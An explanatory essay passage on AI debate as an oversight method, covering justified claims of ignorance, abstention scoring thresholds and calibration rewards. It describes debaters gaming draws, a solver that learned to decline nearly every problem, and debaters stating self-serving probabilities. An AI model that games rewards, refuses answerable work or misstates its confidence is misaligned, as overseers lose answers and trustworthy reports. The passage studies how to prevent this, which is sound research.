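When no test is available and the sources may share a mistake, a debate can end without an answer. Irving and colleagues allowed for this in 2018: they wanted the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it can show that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, one debater might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. The other could rebut this by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

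A debater can prove a claim of ignorance about a board game by playing it. If the debate allows only 100 moves, one side can claim that the game will last too long to settle. That side then tries to hold out while the other tries to win quickly. If the game ends within 100 moves, the claim fails.

A debater could make a similar challenge about the training curve by asking its opponent for a reason that the judge can check. If neither side can give one, the judge records the question as unsettled. Only the judge is ignorant in this case, since both debaters know whether the gain is real. This outcome is better for the honest debater than a verdict that the gain is real, but the lab still doesn't learn about the leak.

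The risk is that every hard question ends in a draw. A debater with a 20% chance of winning would gladly accept a draw that counts as half a win, and it could ask for one whenever a final claim rests on tacit judgment, as almost any might. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor, it similarly learned to decline nearly every problem. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for disputes about test questions. If a panel of AI judges is not unanimous, people decide, and if they cannot, the organisers drop the case. A draw under that rule scores nothing, but it still benefits a debater that would otherwise be penalised for losing.

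### What abstaining costs

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that sets how confident a model must be to answer rather than abstain. For a threshold *τ* between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong one loses *τ*, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *τ*, so the model should answer only if *p* is greater than *τ*. A judge who is 80% sure that the gain is real should say "real" if the threshold is 70% and abstain if it is 90%.

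The right threshold depends on what the lab does with the answer. Say that adopting a method with a real gain is worth 1 unit, and that the lab can also pay half a unit to run a reliable test before it decides. Over 100 cases, 80 of them real, the results are:

| Cost of adopting an artefact | Always say "real" | Always abstain | Always test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 units | 0 | 0 | 30 |
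| 9 units | −100 | 0 | 30 |

When mistakes do little harm, the plausible answer is the best choice, because abstaining throws away 80 real improvements to avoid 20 false ones. Once accepting an artefact does more than 4 units of harm, abstaining is better than guessing. Testing is better than guessing once the harm reaches 2.5 units, so an "unsettled" verdict is most useful when it helps the lab decide where to spend money on a test. If no test exists, the lab keeps its old method, as it would after a verdict of "artefact", but it records the gain as unsettled, so later research does not build on a guess.

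Stating a probability is a milder way to admit ignorance, because it lets each user choose a threshold. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. The honest debater could say it is 85% sure this curve indicates a leak, and the two sides would then argue about whether 85% is too high.

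Training for good abstention and training for honest probabilities turn out to be closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages an abstention reward over all thresholds. With the scoring rule above, a model that states probability *s* answers at every threshold below *s*. If its real chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is

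*p* × *s* − *s*² ÷ 2

which is highest when *s* equals *p*. This is the Brier score in another form, apart from a bonus for being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) generalises the method so that developers can give some thresholds more weight than others.

Probabilities still need a check. Without one, a debater can state whatever figure helps it win, and a calibrated judge stays at 80%. Checks can also show whether debaters admit ignorance too readily. Irving and colleagues observe that a lab would notice if its debaters did this so often that debate became useless, but might not notice individual cases in which they should have answered. The lab could find some of these cases by testing a random share of the "unsettled" questions. If the debaters' privately stated probabilities proved accurate, the lab would know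 that they could have told the judge more. This method would not work for questions that no test can settle.
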